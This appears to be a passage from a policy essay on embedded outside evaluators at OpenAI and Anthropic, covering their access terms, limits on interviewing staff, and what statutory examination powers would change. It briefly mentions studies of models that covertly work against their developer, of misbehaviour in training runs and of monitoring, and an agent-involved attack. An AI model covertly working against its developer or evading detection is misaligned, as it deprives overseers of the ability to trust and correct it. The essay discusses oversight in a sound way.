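In September, Amodei pledged to host outside evaluators and give them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. The White House accord of the same month asked for less. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls.

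The same month, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture has far more staff than METR or Redwood Research, which would help with continuous work at several companies. It also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, says evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. A regulator could use Accenture's findings, but should first ask how the firm separates its evaluations from its commercial work with Anthropic.

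OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations as embedded assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of each:

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
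| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's visit alone comes to about 100 person-weeks, more than the invented examination would take. METR's work may be the most relevant to a regulator of training runs, because it covers checkpoints and records from inside a very large run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Zvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

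Transluce published the fullest account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on any request for further access, and pays for computing power but not for the team's work. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Lawmakers could learn from that list which powers an examiner needs and cannot get by asking.

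### Interviews, internal messages and the dismissed employees

The sharpest criticism is about whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest interviewees, but OpenAI chooses them.

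Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a public regulator would also want evidence beyond one person's word. But an employee who knows that the company must be told about a conversation will probably hesitate to start one.

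Staff access had become more sensitive because three of OpenAI's safety researchers had recently lost their jobs. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week Balesni left.

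OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

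Both sides can be right, since a team can have deep access to a model and very little access to the people who built it. Access to the model matters more for most of Apollo's technical questions. For checking a report, interviews and internal messages may matter more, because they show what managers knew when they signed it. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who saw a colleague lose a job after working with outside investigators may now be more careful about what they say.

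### What a legal power would change

A statute could remove several of these limits. It could require the company to admit any qualified examiner, and let examiners choose whom to interview and which messages to read, as American bank examiners can. It could also protect employees who answer their questions. Apollo can already interview staff by agreement, whereas the EU's AI Office has no clear power to interview staff about a general-purpose model.

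Compulsion would also cover companies that decline to take part voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments expose a willing company to embarrassment and lawsuits while sparing one that refuses. The published findings from inside live systems come from only two developers, both of which had reasons to look open, and a company with something to hide might behave very differently.

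A company might become less helpful once the law was involved. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI explained their systems to people the company had invited, which probably saved the visitors weeks. A company that expected a fine might send every question through its lawyers. California has already experienced this with its subpoenas to OpenAI. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by keeping routine examinations separate from punishment. Most findings would then lead to a repair and a return visit, and only lies or refusals would lead to a fine.

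No law can give examiners records that no longer exist. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, because some machines had reset and some jobs had ended early. A law that lets examiners see records should therefore also list the records developers must keep, including job logs, checkpoints, test transcripts and records of the agents' own activity.

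None of the 2026 visits set out to check how much compute a company had used for training, so the assumption that examiners would notice a false figure four times in five remains untested. Before relying on it, a regulator could ask a willing developer to plant 20 false entries in a copy of its records and have a team of examiners search for them. If the team found 16, the estimate would be 80%, although with so few entries the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.
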